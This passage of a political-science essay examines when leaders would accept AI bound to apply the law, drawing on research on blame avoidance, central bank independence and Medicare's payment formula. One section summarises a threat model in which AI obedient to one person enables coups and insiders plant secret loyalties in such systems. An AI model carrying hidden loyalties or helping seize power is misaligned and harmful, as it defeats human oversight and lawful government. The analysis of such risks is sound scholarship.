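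Britons who trusted the government more were more supportive of AI helping politicians, but they opposed AI deciding for politicians about as much as other Britons did. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both. A well-liked British prime minister therefore could not rely on trust in the government to make binding AI acceptable.

The survey question did not describe binding AI, and people might be more comfortable with a system that applies laws passed by parliament than with "robots". They have also had two more years to get used to AI since the survey. Pickering and colleagues measured support for an idea and did not ask whether anyone would vote against a politician who adopted it. But *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less willing to join a political discussion run by AI than an identical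 one run by humans. This suggests that some of the resistance is to AI itself, whatever it does.

A leader cares most about the reaction of supporters. For *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, had been appointed by Donald Trump, a Republican, and reappointed by Joe Biden, a Democrat, so the survey could truthfully link him to either party. Respondents supported the AI more when they read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell than when they read that a president from their own party had. Among people whose view of Powell's party changed because of what they read, support rose by more than 45%.

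Voters seem to prefer their own side's officials to an AI, and to like an AI more when the alternative is an opponent. A president who accepted a binding AI would then mostly please people who voted against them, while supporters would feel they had won the election but lost the power that came with it. The comparison with the head of the Federal Reserve is loose, because that official is unelected and already independent of the president. But people are probably more loyal to a president than to a central banker whose party many of them had to be told, so the effect could well be larger for a president.

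### When politicians give up credit anyway

Politicians often give up credit to escape blame, as Weaver showed with indexed benefits. They can benefit even if they lose a larger share of the credit than of the blame, as long as blame hurts them enough. Some decisions also earn little credit. Few finance ministers expect thanks for cutting pensions, so they would lose very little credit if an AI made the cuts.

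Weaver expected politicians to concentrate on avoiding blame when a policy does great harm to some of their constituents and brings large benefits to others. The economist Charlotte Twight argued in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* that when they do this depends on whether they can hide the harm. Until the 1930s, members of Congress openly protected the asbestos industry with tariffs of 10 to 40%. By the mid-1930s, some officials knew that asbestos dust could kill. The Bureau of Mines had told a company in 1932 that it was one of the most dangerous dusts known, yet the bureau's yearbook mentioned no articles on the health risks between 1935 and 1963.

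Congress kept subsidising asbestos production after the Second World War, and members quietly claimed credit with the industry. Twight argues that under Weaver's theory they would have switched to avoiding blame once the danger was known inside the government. They did not switch until about 1970. By then Congress could no longer keep the danger from the public, because many people who had breathed the dust in wartime shipyards were falling ill, lawsuits were spreading and the press was paying attention.

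Congress then gave several agencies power over asbestos and criticised them when something went wrong. In 1979 a television station reported that some hairdryers were blowing out asbestos fibres. The Consumer Product Safety Commission already had a report that hairdryers contained asbestos, but had chosen not to pursue it. After the broadcast, members of Congress called in the commission's chairman and attacked the agency in public hearings. In 1984 one congressman admitted that it was popular in an election year to "heap all kinds of abuse on EPA", the Environmental Protection Agency.

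If leaders behave like Congress, they will accept binding AI for decisions whose costs voters can already see, but resist it where they still get credit and the costs stay hidden. With secret surveillance, for example, a leader can take credit for arrests while few people learn who was watched by mistake. Binding AI could prevent serious abuses there, but the leader has little blame to avoid.

Congress has also delegated without giving up credit. A 1986 law required the EPA to write rules on asbestos in schools, and the EPA had a committee of interested organisations draft them. Members could take credit for protecting children and blame the EPA for any problems with the rules, and the EPA could blame the committee. Schoenbrod complained about this deal. It worked partly because Congress remained free to criticise the agency and pass another law, whereas a leader could not simply order a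 binding AI to change course. A single member of Congress also had less personal credit at stake than a president would.

### Credit for adopting the rule

A leader might make up for the lost credit by claiming credit for adopting the AI. A president could campaign on having taken politics out of pensions, or on having made it impossible for the police to ignore the law. Members of Congress did something similar when they passed laws on asbestos in schools in 1980, 1984 and 1986. They claimed credit for trying to fix the problem even though the 1980 programme never received any money. Mayhew described a related strategy, position-taking, in which politicians earn support for holding the right view whether or not they achieve anything.

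The blog-post experiment also offers some support. Robin kept most of the credit when the AI had learned from Robin's own writing, so a leader who helped write the rule might keep some credit for the AI's later decisions. But Earp and colleagues found that the personal model did not reduce Robin's blame. A leader who tells voters that the AI's good decisions are his or her own will find it hard to disown the bad ones.

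The larger problem is that a leader gets credit for adopting the rule only once but loses some credit for every popular decision the AI makes afterward. Suppose a leader would make ten popular decisions in a term, each worth one unit of credit, and leaving them to the AI reduces that credit by 30%, the same percentage as the graphic designer's pay cut. The leader loses three units per term, so adoption has to bring in three units to make up for one term and six to make up for two. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why adoption suits a leader who is about to leave office better than one who expects to stay.

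The leader can keep reminding voters about the AI, but a reminder isn't news the way a tax cut is. Congress avoided this problem by passing new laws. A leader could similarly keep changing the AI's rules and announce each change, but every announcement would remind voters that the leader still controls what the AI does, which would weaken the leader's excuse when something goes wrong.

Later leaders would be better shielded from blame, but they would get no credit for adopting the AI and would still lose credit for the decisions it makes. The arrangement would therefore be much better for a successor who has to cut spending than for one who has money to give away.

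## What changes when the leader's hold on office is at stake?

In Weaver's account, leaders avoid blame to keep office, so a leader would be foolish to give up office to avoid blame. Yet a leader who accepts a binding AI might lose office if the AI refused the one order that could have kept the leader in power.

### Orders a threatened leader might give

A leader who is about to lose power may want to defy a court, delay a vote or use force on protesters. Suppose a constitutional court rules that a president cannot run for a third term. The president orders the election authority to put the president on the ballot, but the AI that prepares the ballots declines because of the ruling. The president tries to postpone the election by decree, but the AI keeps to the statutory date. Protesters gather, the president orders the police to open fire, and the AI that controls the police drones refuses.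 The president could truthfully tell supporters that the AI had made a third term impossible, but that excuse is of little use to someone who has lost the presidency.

Some of these acts can be lawful. Many prime ministers can choose the date of an election, and emergency laws often allow a government to ban gatherings. A binding AI would carry out such orders, and a leader with a loyal legislature could change the law to allow more of them. Leaders therefore have the most to fear from a binding AI when their opponents control a court or the legislature.

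### Gambling for resurrection

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed a related problem in foreign wars. A head of state knows far more than the public about whether a war is worth fighting, so citizens judge mostly by the result. A leader who expects them to punish a defeat has a reason to keep fighting a losing war. The leader's office is probably lost already, so a worse defeat later would bring no further punishment, while a lucky turn might save it.

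Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of keeping office if the war ends now and a 25% chance if it continues. The legislature has voted to stop funding the war, and a binding AI that runs military supply will refuse to send anything more to the front. The leader could accept this and tell voters that the law left no choice. Even if that excuse raised the chance of keeping office from 10% to 15%, continuing the war would still give a 25% chance, so the leader would want to get rid of the AI.

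The same excuse would change the decision of a leader who has a 70% chance of staying in office if the war ends and a 72% chance if it continues, because five extra points would raise the chance under peace to 75%. A blame shield can change a leader's decision when the two chances are close, but they usually aren't close for a desperate leader.

These figures are all invented, and the evidence that leaders gamble in this way is mixed. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders who held power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. International conflict had little effect on whether leaders lost office by regular means, such as elections and term limits. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush, for example, both won wars and then lost elections. Conflict had a much larger effect on irregular removal, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations. Leaders who started a conflict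 were less likely to be removed this way, and leaders who lost one were more likely to be. A gamble on war therefore makes most sense for a leader who fears a coup, and an ordinary democratic leader would gain less from it than the example assumes.

### What happens to leaders afterwards

Leaders worry more about coups than elections partly because losing office in a coup is more likely to lead to punishment. Goemans recorded what happened to each leader in the year after leaving office, and found that 92% of those who left by regular means escaped punishment, compared with 20% of those removed irregularly. Of the leaders removed irregularly, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% were killed.

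Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) gives lower figures for all non-Western rulers who had left power since 1989, of whom 6.5% went to jail and 2% were killed. In sub-Saharan Africa, more than a third of deposed rulers suffered exile, jail or death.

Fear of punishment may itself cause some violent exits, since leaders who expect prison may refuse to leave until someone forces them out. Goemans's one-year limit also misses slow prosecutions. Jacques Chirac lost his immunity when he left the French presidency in 2007 and counts as having retired safely by this measure, but in 2011 a court convicted him of misusing public money.

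In the war example, fear of punishment makes continuing the war more attractive and the blame shield more valuable, both by the same proportion. It reduces the relative weight of everything else the leader cares about, such as conscience, reputation and respect for the legislature.

Suppose a leader values keeping office at 1, safe retirement at 0, and exile, prison or death at −5. The chance of punishment after losing office, taken from Goemans, is 8% for a leader who expects a regular exit and 80% for one who expects an irregular exit. Suppose also that defying the legislature goes against the leader's conscience, which subtracts 0.2 from the payoff.

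| | Expects a regular exit | Expects an irregular exit |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from continuing the war, without the shield | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Gain from continuing the war, with the shield | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Cost of defying the legislature | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Decision without the shield | Defy | Defy |
| Decision with the shield | Obey | Defy |

The shield changes the decision of the leader who can probably retire in peace, but only because the cost of 0.2 happens to fall between 0.14 and 0.21. For the shield to change the decision of the leader who expects punishment, that cost would have to be above 0.5.

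A safe way out of office could therefore do more than protection from blame to make a leader accept limits. Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin, who fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought to the death in Libya in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators thought the threat of international prosecution had made Gaddafi doubt that exile would be safe. A binding AI can't offer a leader exile or a pardon, but it could refuse to help a new government unlawfully imprison a former leader.

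### Whose support a leader needs

Blame matters to a leader only if it comes from people who can remove that leader. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. That coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few hundred officers and party officials in a dictatorship.

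The size of the coalition affects how a leader spends money. A ruler with $100 million to share among 1,000 supporters can give each $100,000. Split among 10 million voters, the same sum comes to $10 each, so an elected leader does better to spend it on roads or schools that everyone can use. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's statistical results disappear in tests that properly account for democracy. The basic point about whose anger a ruler has to fear does not depend on those tests.

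An autocrat gains little when an AI is blamed for pension cuts, because pensioners can't vote the autocrat out. The same AI might seriously weaken the autocrat's hold on office if it follows the statute in awarding an army contract that a general expects for a cousin.

| | Secure democrat | Democrat facing prosecution | Autocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose support matters | Voters | Voters, and allies in the legislature | Officers, security chiefs and party officials |
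| Likely result of losing office | Retirement or opposition | A trial, possibly prison | Often exile, prison or death |
| What a binding AI might block | Little that the leader needs | Interference with prosecutors, courts or elections | Bribes, purges and repression |
| Likely attitude to binding AI | Accepts it for unpopular decisions | Accepts it for pensions, resists it for the police and courts | Resists it, unless it also prevents coups |

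The democratic leader facing prosecution is the hardest to predict. Losing votes makes a trial more likely, so this leader may want to avoid blame more than any other and might gladly let a binding AI cut pensions. But the same leader has the strongest reason to keep control of the justice ministry. Accepting binding AI for benefits would therefore not show that the leader would accept it for prosecutions or policing.

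### Obedient AI as a substitute for people

Today, leaders who want to break the law need other people's help. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

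Someone trying to seize or keep power illegally has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, leak the plan or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, and had been built to obey one person, a head of state could do without human help. The paper therefore calls for governments to use AI that follows the law and refuses to assist coups, which is a form of binding AI.

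Their argument also helps explain why a threatened leader would reject binding AI. Suppose a ruler could save an office they value at 100 by breaking up a protest by force, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the troops will obey. Freedom to give the order is then worth 40. With an AI that always obeys, that freedom is worth 100, so a ruler who accepts binding AI gives up 100 instead of 40 for the same protection from blame.

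This is a forecast, and its timing is uncertain. AI agents that can read intercepted messages or run a ministry's payments will probably arrive well before machines that can hold a city square against a crowd. But a ruler doesn't have to replace every soldier. It might be enough to identify the officers who are likely to disobey and move them elsewhere beforehand.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

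Control of nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a high-stakes power, and two leaders have said publicly that they do not want AI to have it. On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time of the meeting, described this as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the dangers of AI to national security.

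Biden and Xi gave up little by promising not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters at the time that neither country had been about to do so, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Wilson (2024) pointed out in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* that the statement was not binding.

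Its standing two years later is unclear. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that Donald Trump and Xi could reaffirm the statement. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

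Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the 2024 statement, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military or nuclear decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

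These statements are limited evidence that leaders keep the gravest powers for themselves, because a leader with no interest in personal power could make them out of fear of an accidental war. They also cover only an AI that acts, by launching weapons or starting an operation, and not one that refuses, for example by declining to pass on an unlawful launch order. A government could argue that such a refusal also takes the decision away from humans. In the United States, human control over the use of nuclear weapons mostly means control by the president, who alone can order a strike.

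Perhaps more tellingly, Bessent listed the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip. If leaders were mainly trying to avoid blame, one might expect them to play down their responsibility for military decisions, yet Trump's government claimed credit for keeping humans responsible. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems than on other AI or nuclear questions. One reason may be that leaders can promise to keep control over nuclear weapons without giving up anything they want.

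### Binding the next government

Leaders do sometimes create institutions that can stop them, even where the stakes are high. Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) explains strong constitutional courts as a kind of insurance. A party has little use for a court that can overrule the government if it expects to govern for decades, but wants one if it may soon be in opposition, because the court will protect it from whoever governs next. Ginsburg compared Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea, and argued that politicians created stronger courts where power was more evenly divided when they wrote the constitution.

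The same reasoning could apply to binding AI. Suppose a party loses 5 units for each year in government, because the AI blocks things the party wants to do, and gains 6 for each year in opposition, because the AI blocks what its rivals would do to it. A party that expects to govern for four of the next ten years loses 20 and gains 36, so it should accept. A party that expects to govern for eight of them loses 40 and gains only 12.

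Matthew Stephenson's *When the Devil Turns...* (2003) uses a mathematical model to explain why a party in power would obey a court that rules against it. Each party accepts unfavorable rulings so that the other will do the same later. This works if elections are competitive, the court's rulings are moderate, and both parties dislike risk and care about the future. For a binding AI, moderate rulings would mean refusing clear abuses while leaving ordinary policy alone.

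A leader gambling for resurrection fails the last two conditions, because they take large risks and care mostly about surviving the next few months. Insurance is more likely to appeal to a leader who expects to lose and can accept losing. Even that leader could cheat by passing a law that binds the AI only from the day the next government takes office. The successor could repeal the law just as easily, unless the constitution made that difficult.

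How much a binding AI would protect a leader who fears prison depends on whether the charges are genuine. An AI that follows the law would refuse to help a new government jail the former leader without a trial, but it would assist an ordinary corruption prosecution. An honest leader with vengeful opponents would therefore gain far more from it than a corrupt one.

A party that accepts binding AI as insurance wants protection from its rivals' power, which is a different motive from avoiding blame. It would want that protection even if voters never blamed anyone. Its reasons are also strongest for the police, the courts and elections, where the desire to avoid blame is a poor reason to accept binding AI.

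### Binding oneself to win trust

Rulers may also accept limits because others won't lend to them or work with them otherwise. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast described how English kings before 1688 borrowed money and sometimes failed to repay it, so lenders were wary. After the revolution that year, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, because lenders now believed they would be repaid.

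Economic historians still argue about how much of this growth came from the new constitution. The case is also a poor example of a ruler volunteering to be bound, since Parliament had just replaced one king and could set terms for the next. But it shows what a ruler can gain from a limit that others believe in. A government that let a binding AI make its debt payments, with no way for the finance minister to stop them, might borrow more cheaply for the same reason. A right to override the AI would weaken the promise to pay, a problem discussed in "Would a right to override keep leaders willing to be bound?"

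Dictators have a more urgent need for trust. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell to coups by insiders. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies watch for signs that he is taking power from them, and may rebel because of a mistaken suspicion. Regular meetings of a council or ruling party let them see what he is doing, which makes unnecessary coups less likely. The meetings help only while the allies are strong enough to punish him for breaking the rules.

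If a binding AI controlled the army's communications and refused unlawful orders from anyone, it could block both the dictator's purges and the generals' coups, which a council cannot do. Most leaders fare badly after a coup, so some autocrats might give up the power to purge in return for that protection. Davidson and colleagues also warn that insiders could build secret loyalties into an AI that obeys one person, which makes such a system less safe for a ruler than it sounds. To accept a binding AI, the ruler would have to believe that it had no secret loyalties either.

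Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) suggests that mainly weak rulers would make such bargains. Meng found that among African leaders after independence, those who came to power weak were more likely to share it, for instance by appointing a vice president or defence minister who stayed in the post and by setting rules for succession. Ahmadou Ahidjo built such institutions in Cameroon after a weak start, whereas Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, who was strong from the beginning, largely did without them.

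A ruler who accepts a binding AI out of weakness has little reason to keep it after becoming strong. Whether the AI then survives depends on whether the lenders, allies or rivals who wanted it can still defend it. "Do leaders turn against rules and bodies that once shielded them?" covers leaders' attacks on central banks, which raise the same problem.

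## Do leaders turn against rules and bodies that once shielded them?

A leader who has grown no stronger since accepting a limit can still turn against it, because blaming the limit makes it easier to remove. Suppose a prime minister lets a binding AI set pensions according to a statute. Whenever pensions fall, the prime minister blames the AI, and a few more voters come to dislike it. Years later, the AI blocks a bonus that the prime minister has promised before an election. By then hardly anyone would defend the AI, and the prime minister can appeal to voters by offering to abolish it.

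The prime minister accepts the constraint and blames it for unpopular results, which lowers its public standing. When it later blocks something the prime minister badly wants, removing it is politically easier than it would have been at the start.

### The condition for staying bound

Whether a leader gets rid of a constraint depends on three quantities. S is what the shield is still worth, meaning the blame it will remove in future minus the credit it will take away. K is the cost of removal, such as lost votes, court cases and frightened lenders. V is the value of whatever the constraint is blocking. The leader stays bound as long as

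S + K > V.

The inequality in the first section also contained V, but multiplied it by the small chance that the AI would ever block something vital. Once the AI has done so, the leader faces the whole loss. So it can be in a leader's interest to accept a binding AI and, a few years later, to remove it.

In that section's invented figures for routine benefit cuts, the leader escaped 3.0 units of blame and lost 0.8 units of credit, a net gain of 2.2. If the leader expects three more rounds of cuts, S is 6.6. Suppose V is 10, as before, and the leader would have lost 5 by removing the AI when it was new. S plus that loss is 11.6, which is more than V, so the leader would have stayed bound. If years of blaming the AI have since reduced the loss to 3, the total is 9.6 and the leader removes the AI.

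Blaming the AI may also reduce S, because voters who have often heard that the AI is cruel will ask why the leader keeps it. But it may have little effect on K if the cost of removal comes mainly from courts or lenders, who don't judge an institution by a leader's speeches. The danger is greatest for a constraint protected only by public opinion.

Removing a constraint can mean abolishing it, weakening its legal powers or putting loyal people in charge of it. An override sets aside a single decision and leaves the constraint in place. The section "Would a right to override keep leaders willing to be bound?" covers Susanne Lohmann's model of override costs.

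### Resentment, calculation and show

Leaders who attack a constraint don't always want to remove it. Rajan (2019), a former governor of India's central bank, describes two other motives in *Central banks are the fall guys*. He argues that politicians came to resent sharing the stage with the central bankers who had responded so forcefully to the 2008 financial crisis. He also calls the central bank "the perfect scapegoat" for a populist leader who fears a recession. Leaders who want a scapegoat attack the central bank for show and need it to survive so that they can blame it again.

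These motives predict different behaviour:

| | Resentment | Calculated removal | Attack for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the leader attacks | When the body gets attention or praise | When it blocks something valuable | When results are bad, especially before elections |
| What the leader does | Punishes individuals, even at a loss | Changes laws or appointments by the cheapest route | Makes speeches and does little else |
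| If the body gives way | Keeps attacking | Stops | Stops until the next bad result |
| If removal becomes cheap | Removes it | Removes it if it still blocks something | Leaves it in place |

Speeches alone aren't enough to tell the motives apart, since a leader may say the same things in all three cases. The leader's actions when the rule or body becomes easy to remove are better evidence, but leaders rarely get such an opportunity, so most cases can still be interpreted in more than one way.

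### How often leaders attack central banks

Central banks set interest rates, and most governments have given them legal protection from political orders. Politicians usually want lower rates than central bankers do, because cheap borrowing helps growth before an election and the inflation comes later. As with a binding AI, a leader can't simply order a central bank to change its decision, but unlike the AI, the bank is run by people, who can yield to pressure.

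*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) uses regular country reports to record political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10% of them faced pressure, nearly always for looser monetary policy. Binder's *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* extends the data into 2019 and finds that 6% faced pressure in an average quarter and 39% had faced it at least once since 2010. If pressure fell at random, about nine in ten would have faced it over that period. Most leaders therefore leave their central banks alone, and the pressure comes repeatedly from leaders in a few countries.

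Legal protection does not explain which bodies leaders leave alone. Across the whole sample, Binder found almost no relationship between a central bank's legal independence and how often it faced pressure. Turkey's central bank ranked around the 90th percentile for legal independence, yet faced pressure in 60% of quarters. A body's formal independence, meaning its freedom from the leader under the law, can therefore differ from its actual independence, meaning the freedom it has in practice. The strongest predictor of pressure was a nationalist executive or ruling party.

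These figures probably miss private threats, as Binder acknowledges. They also don't record whether the leaders had previously used the bank as a blame shield, so they can show whether leaders attack constraints but not whether earlier blame made the attacks easier.

Attacks can succeed without any change in the law. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports. Populist governments were more likely than others to publicly pressure their central banks, unless financial markets restrained them. They were also more likely to get lower interest rates. Gavin and Manger explain this with a model of crisis bargaining, in which a government willing to accept the damage from a public fight can often make a legally independent bank back down.

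A leader can therefore keep a central bank because it gives way under pressure. If a binding AI followed the law whatever the leader said about it, a leader who badly wanted something it refused would have to change the law, replace the system or do without. If central banks survive in large part because they give way at the right moment, their record makes binding AI look safer from removal than it would be.

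The leader's own party may also be an obstacle to an attack. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, in *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence* (2025), studied democracies where the ruling party exists mainly to serve its leader's career. They measured this personalism from facts that predate the leader's time in office, such as whether the leader had founded the party. As personalism rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the chance that the government would press the central bank for easier money in a given quarter rose from 1% to 4%. They reason that politicians in such parties don't object because they owe their careers to the leader.

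Personalist parties also weakened the laws that protect central banks, but mainly where courts and legislatures were weak. Where courts and legislatures were strong, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The data on laws include only changes that passed, so they omit leaders who tried to weaken the law but lost the vote.

### Changing the law or changing the governor

Leaders who want to control a central bank can rewrite its statute or replace the person who runs it. In *Does Populism Erode Central Bank Independence?* (2026), Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan compared these methods in about 60 countries between 1996 and 2018. When populism rose within a country, the legal independence of its central bank fell by about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another. Populist governments were no more likely than others to remove governors before their terms ended. Scheurer and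 colleagues suggest that leaders avoid dismissing governors because dismissals are conspicuous and can alarm investors, and that pressure may make dismissals unnecessary.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, seem at first to contradict this. Their study for the International Monetary Fund covers 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks from 2000 to 2024. They judged that 50 of the changes (38%) had a political motive. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies.

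The two studies count different things. Bolhuis and colleagues include governors who left at the end of their terms, if news reports pointed to friction with the government or a political choice of successor. One example is Rajan, whose term in India ended in 2016 after weeks of public attacks. He did not get the two-year extension that governors had customarily received. A leader who waits for a term to end can get a friendlier governor without having to dismiss anyone.

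Political replacements are less common than the 38% suggests, because most years pass without a change of governor. The 28 central banks had 50 political replacements over 25 years, or about one per bank every 14 years. The rate was about one every nine years in emerging markets and one every 55 in advanced economies. The replacements were also concentrated, with 11 of the 28 banks having none.

Bolhuis and colleagues found that after the announcement of a political replacement of a central bank governor, interest rates fell and both economic growth and inflation rose. A leader who has an election next year may be content with that. Where the new governor held unorthodox views, such as favouring close cooperation with the finance ministry, long-term inflation expectations rose by about a percentage point more than in comparable countries, which the leader's successors may have to deal with.

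In Argentina, the attack on the central bank was clearly calculated. Binder recounts that President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner depended on generous spending to stay popular, and in 2010 began using the bank's reserves to pay for it. The governor, Martín Redrado, resigned, and a more compliant successor took over. In 2012 the government changed the bank's charter to remove the rule that had kept some of those reserves out of its reach. But Kirchner doesn't seem to have needed years of blaming the bank first, and she had inherited its independence from earlier governments.

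*Silence is golden* (Demiralp, 2024) reports that Turkey changed its central bank governor six times in the six years up to 2024. Public criticism of the bank fell sharply as its independence weakened. That fits a calculated effort to remove the bank's independence much better than it fits attacks made out of resentment or for show. After the elections of May 2023, the bank raised interest rates by 40 percentage points in eight months. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had long demanded low rates, so he had apparently decided that unpopular increases were politically safe once the voting was over.

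### Trump and the Federal Reserve

Donald Trump's conflict with the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the most closely documented attack on a constraint of this kind. Trump appointed Jerome Powell as the Fed's chairman in his first term, then repeatedly criticised the Fed for keeping interest rates too high. Demiralp found that Trump's comments up to August 2020 had no significant influence on the Fed's decisions.

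He went further in his second term. On 25 August 2025 he told Lisa Cook, one of the seven members of the Federal Reserve's board of governors, that he was firing her over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before joining the board. She denies it. No president had ever tried to remove a governor, which the law allows only "for cause", and Cook sued. The Justice Department also tried to investigate Powell over testimony about a building renovation, but a judge threw out its subpoenas and the department later dropped the case, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026).

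The Supreme Court ruled for Cook by 5 votes to 4 on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that the governors' protection is constitutional and that a president must give governors notice and a hearing before removing them. Cook could stay in office while the case continued. The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause, but it said the threshold was substantial and depended partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's duties.

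Trump responded to the ruling by saying he would "take appropriate action immediately" to remove Cook (AP, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026). A footnote in the ruling had left him free to try again with proper procedure. On 9 October he set up a committee of inquiry (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). It consists of his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook's lawyers called it a façade for a decision already made and said on 17 November that she would not appear at the hearing (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing is due on 14 December (24/7 Wall St., *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14*, 2026).

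On 16 September, weeks before the midterm elections and with inflation at 3.4%, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise rates by a quarter of a point, against Trump's wishes. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed to succeed Powell, voted for the rise and defended it. Trump called it "a raise against Trump", but blamed the other members and stood by Warsh (Pringle, 2026). He said he had told Warsh to vote with the others because Warsh's vote would make no difference.

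Those remarks look like an attack for show, since they gave voters someone to blame for high borrowing costs and spared the one member whose appointment voters would connect with Trump. His effort to remove Governor Cook seems more calculated, because it would let him appoint someone friendlier. He spent ten months trying to fire her and started again after losing in the Supreme Court, which a leader who only wanted a scapegoat would be unlikely to do.

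But Cook has only one of the committee's 12 votes, so her removal alone could not have stopped a unanimous rise. It might still have frightened other members. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned of this in a separate opinion, writing that the public does not benefit if a president can intimidate members.

Trump's government seems unwilling or afraid to end the Federal Reserve's independence altogether. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the same day, it persuaded the Court that similar protections for the Federal Trade Commission were unconstitutional. It never made that argument about the Federal Reserve, and Justice Clarence Thomas raised the question himself in his dissent. The government may have held back because it fears the markets, and it may also find it useful to have someone else to blame.

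Trump's conflict with the Federal Reserve only partly supports the idea that leaders turn against bodies that once shielded them. He blamed the Fed and tried to weaken it when it resisted lower interest rates. But he inherited its independence, and years of blaming it did not make Governor Lisa Cook easy to remove, because a statute and a court protected her.

### Medicare's payment formula

Automatic rules are a closer comparison than central banks for an AI that acts, because a formula exercises no judgement and a leader can't intimidate it. The United States long used one in Medicare, its public health insurance for older people. In 1997 Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula to control what Medicare paid doctors. It compared total spending on doctors' services with a target linked to economic growth. If spending rose above the target, fees would fall.

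Fees fell by about 5% in 2002. Congress then stopped every later cut, passing 17 laws between 2003 and 2014. In April 2015 it replaced the formula, by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

Members of Congress gained more by stopping the fee cuts than they would have by blaming the formula for them. In principle, they could have told angry doctors that the formula set the fees. But Congress could stop the cuts, so letting them happen would have looked like a choice. Stopping them also brought thanks from doctors and from patients who feared losing their doctors.

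The formula became harder to enforce over time because it added up overspending from year to year, and many of the laws postponed a cut without forgiving the excess. By 2014 the pending cut was about 24%. In the condition for staying bound, V grew each time Congress put off the problem. An AI that enforced a similar rule would carry the same risk, because a leader who had suspended it for several years could not switch it back on without causing far more pain than it had caused originally.

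Congress took 12 years to repeal a formula that it refused to obey, largely because of its budget accounting. Official forecasts assumed that the formula's cuts would happen, so repeal would have counted as well over $100 billion in new spending. A short postponement cost much less. The high cost of repeal kept the formula in law but didn't make anyone follow it. If a leader can easily suspend a binding AI, making it hard to abolish may likewise keep it in place without making the leader obey it.

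### The board that never met

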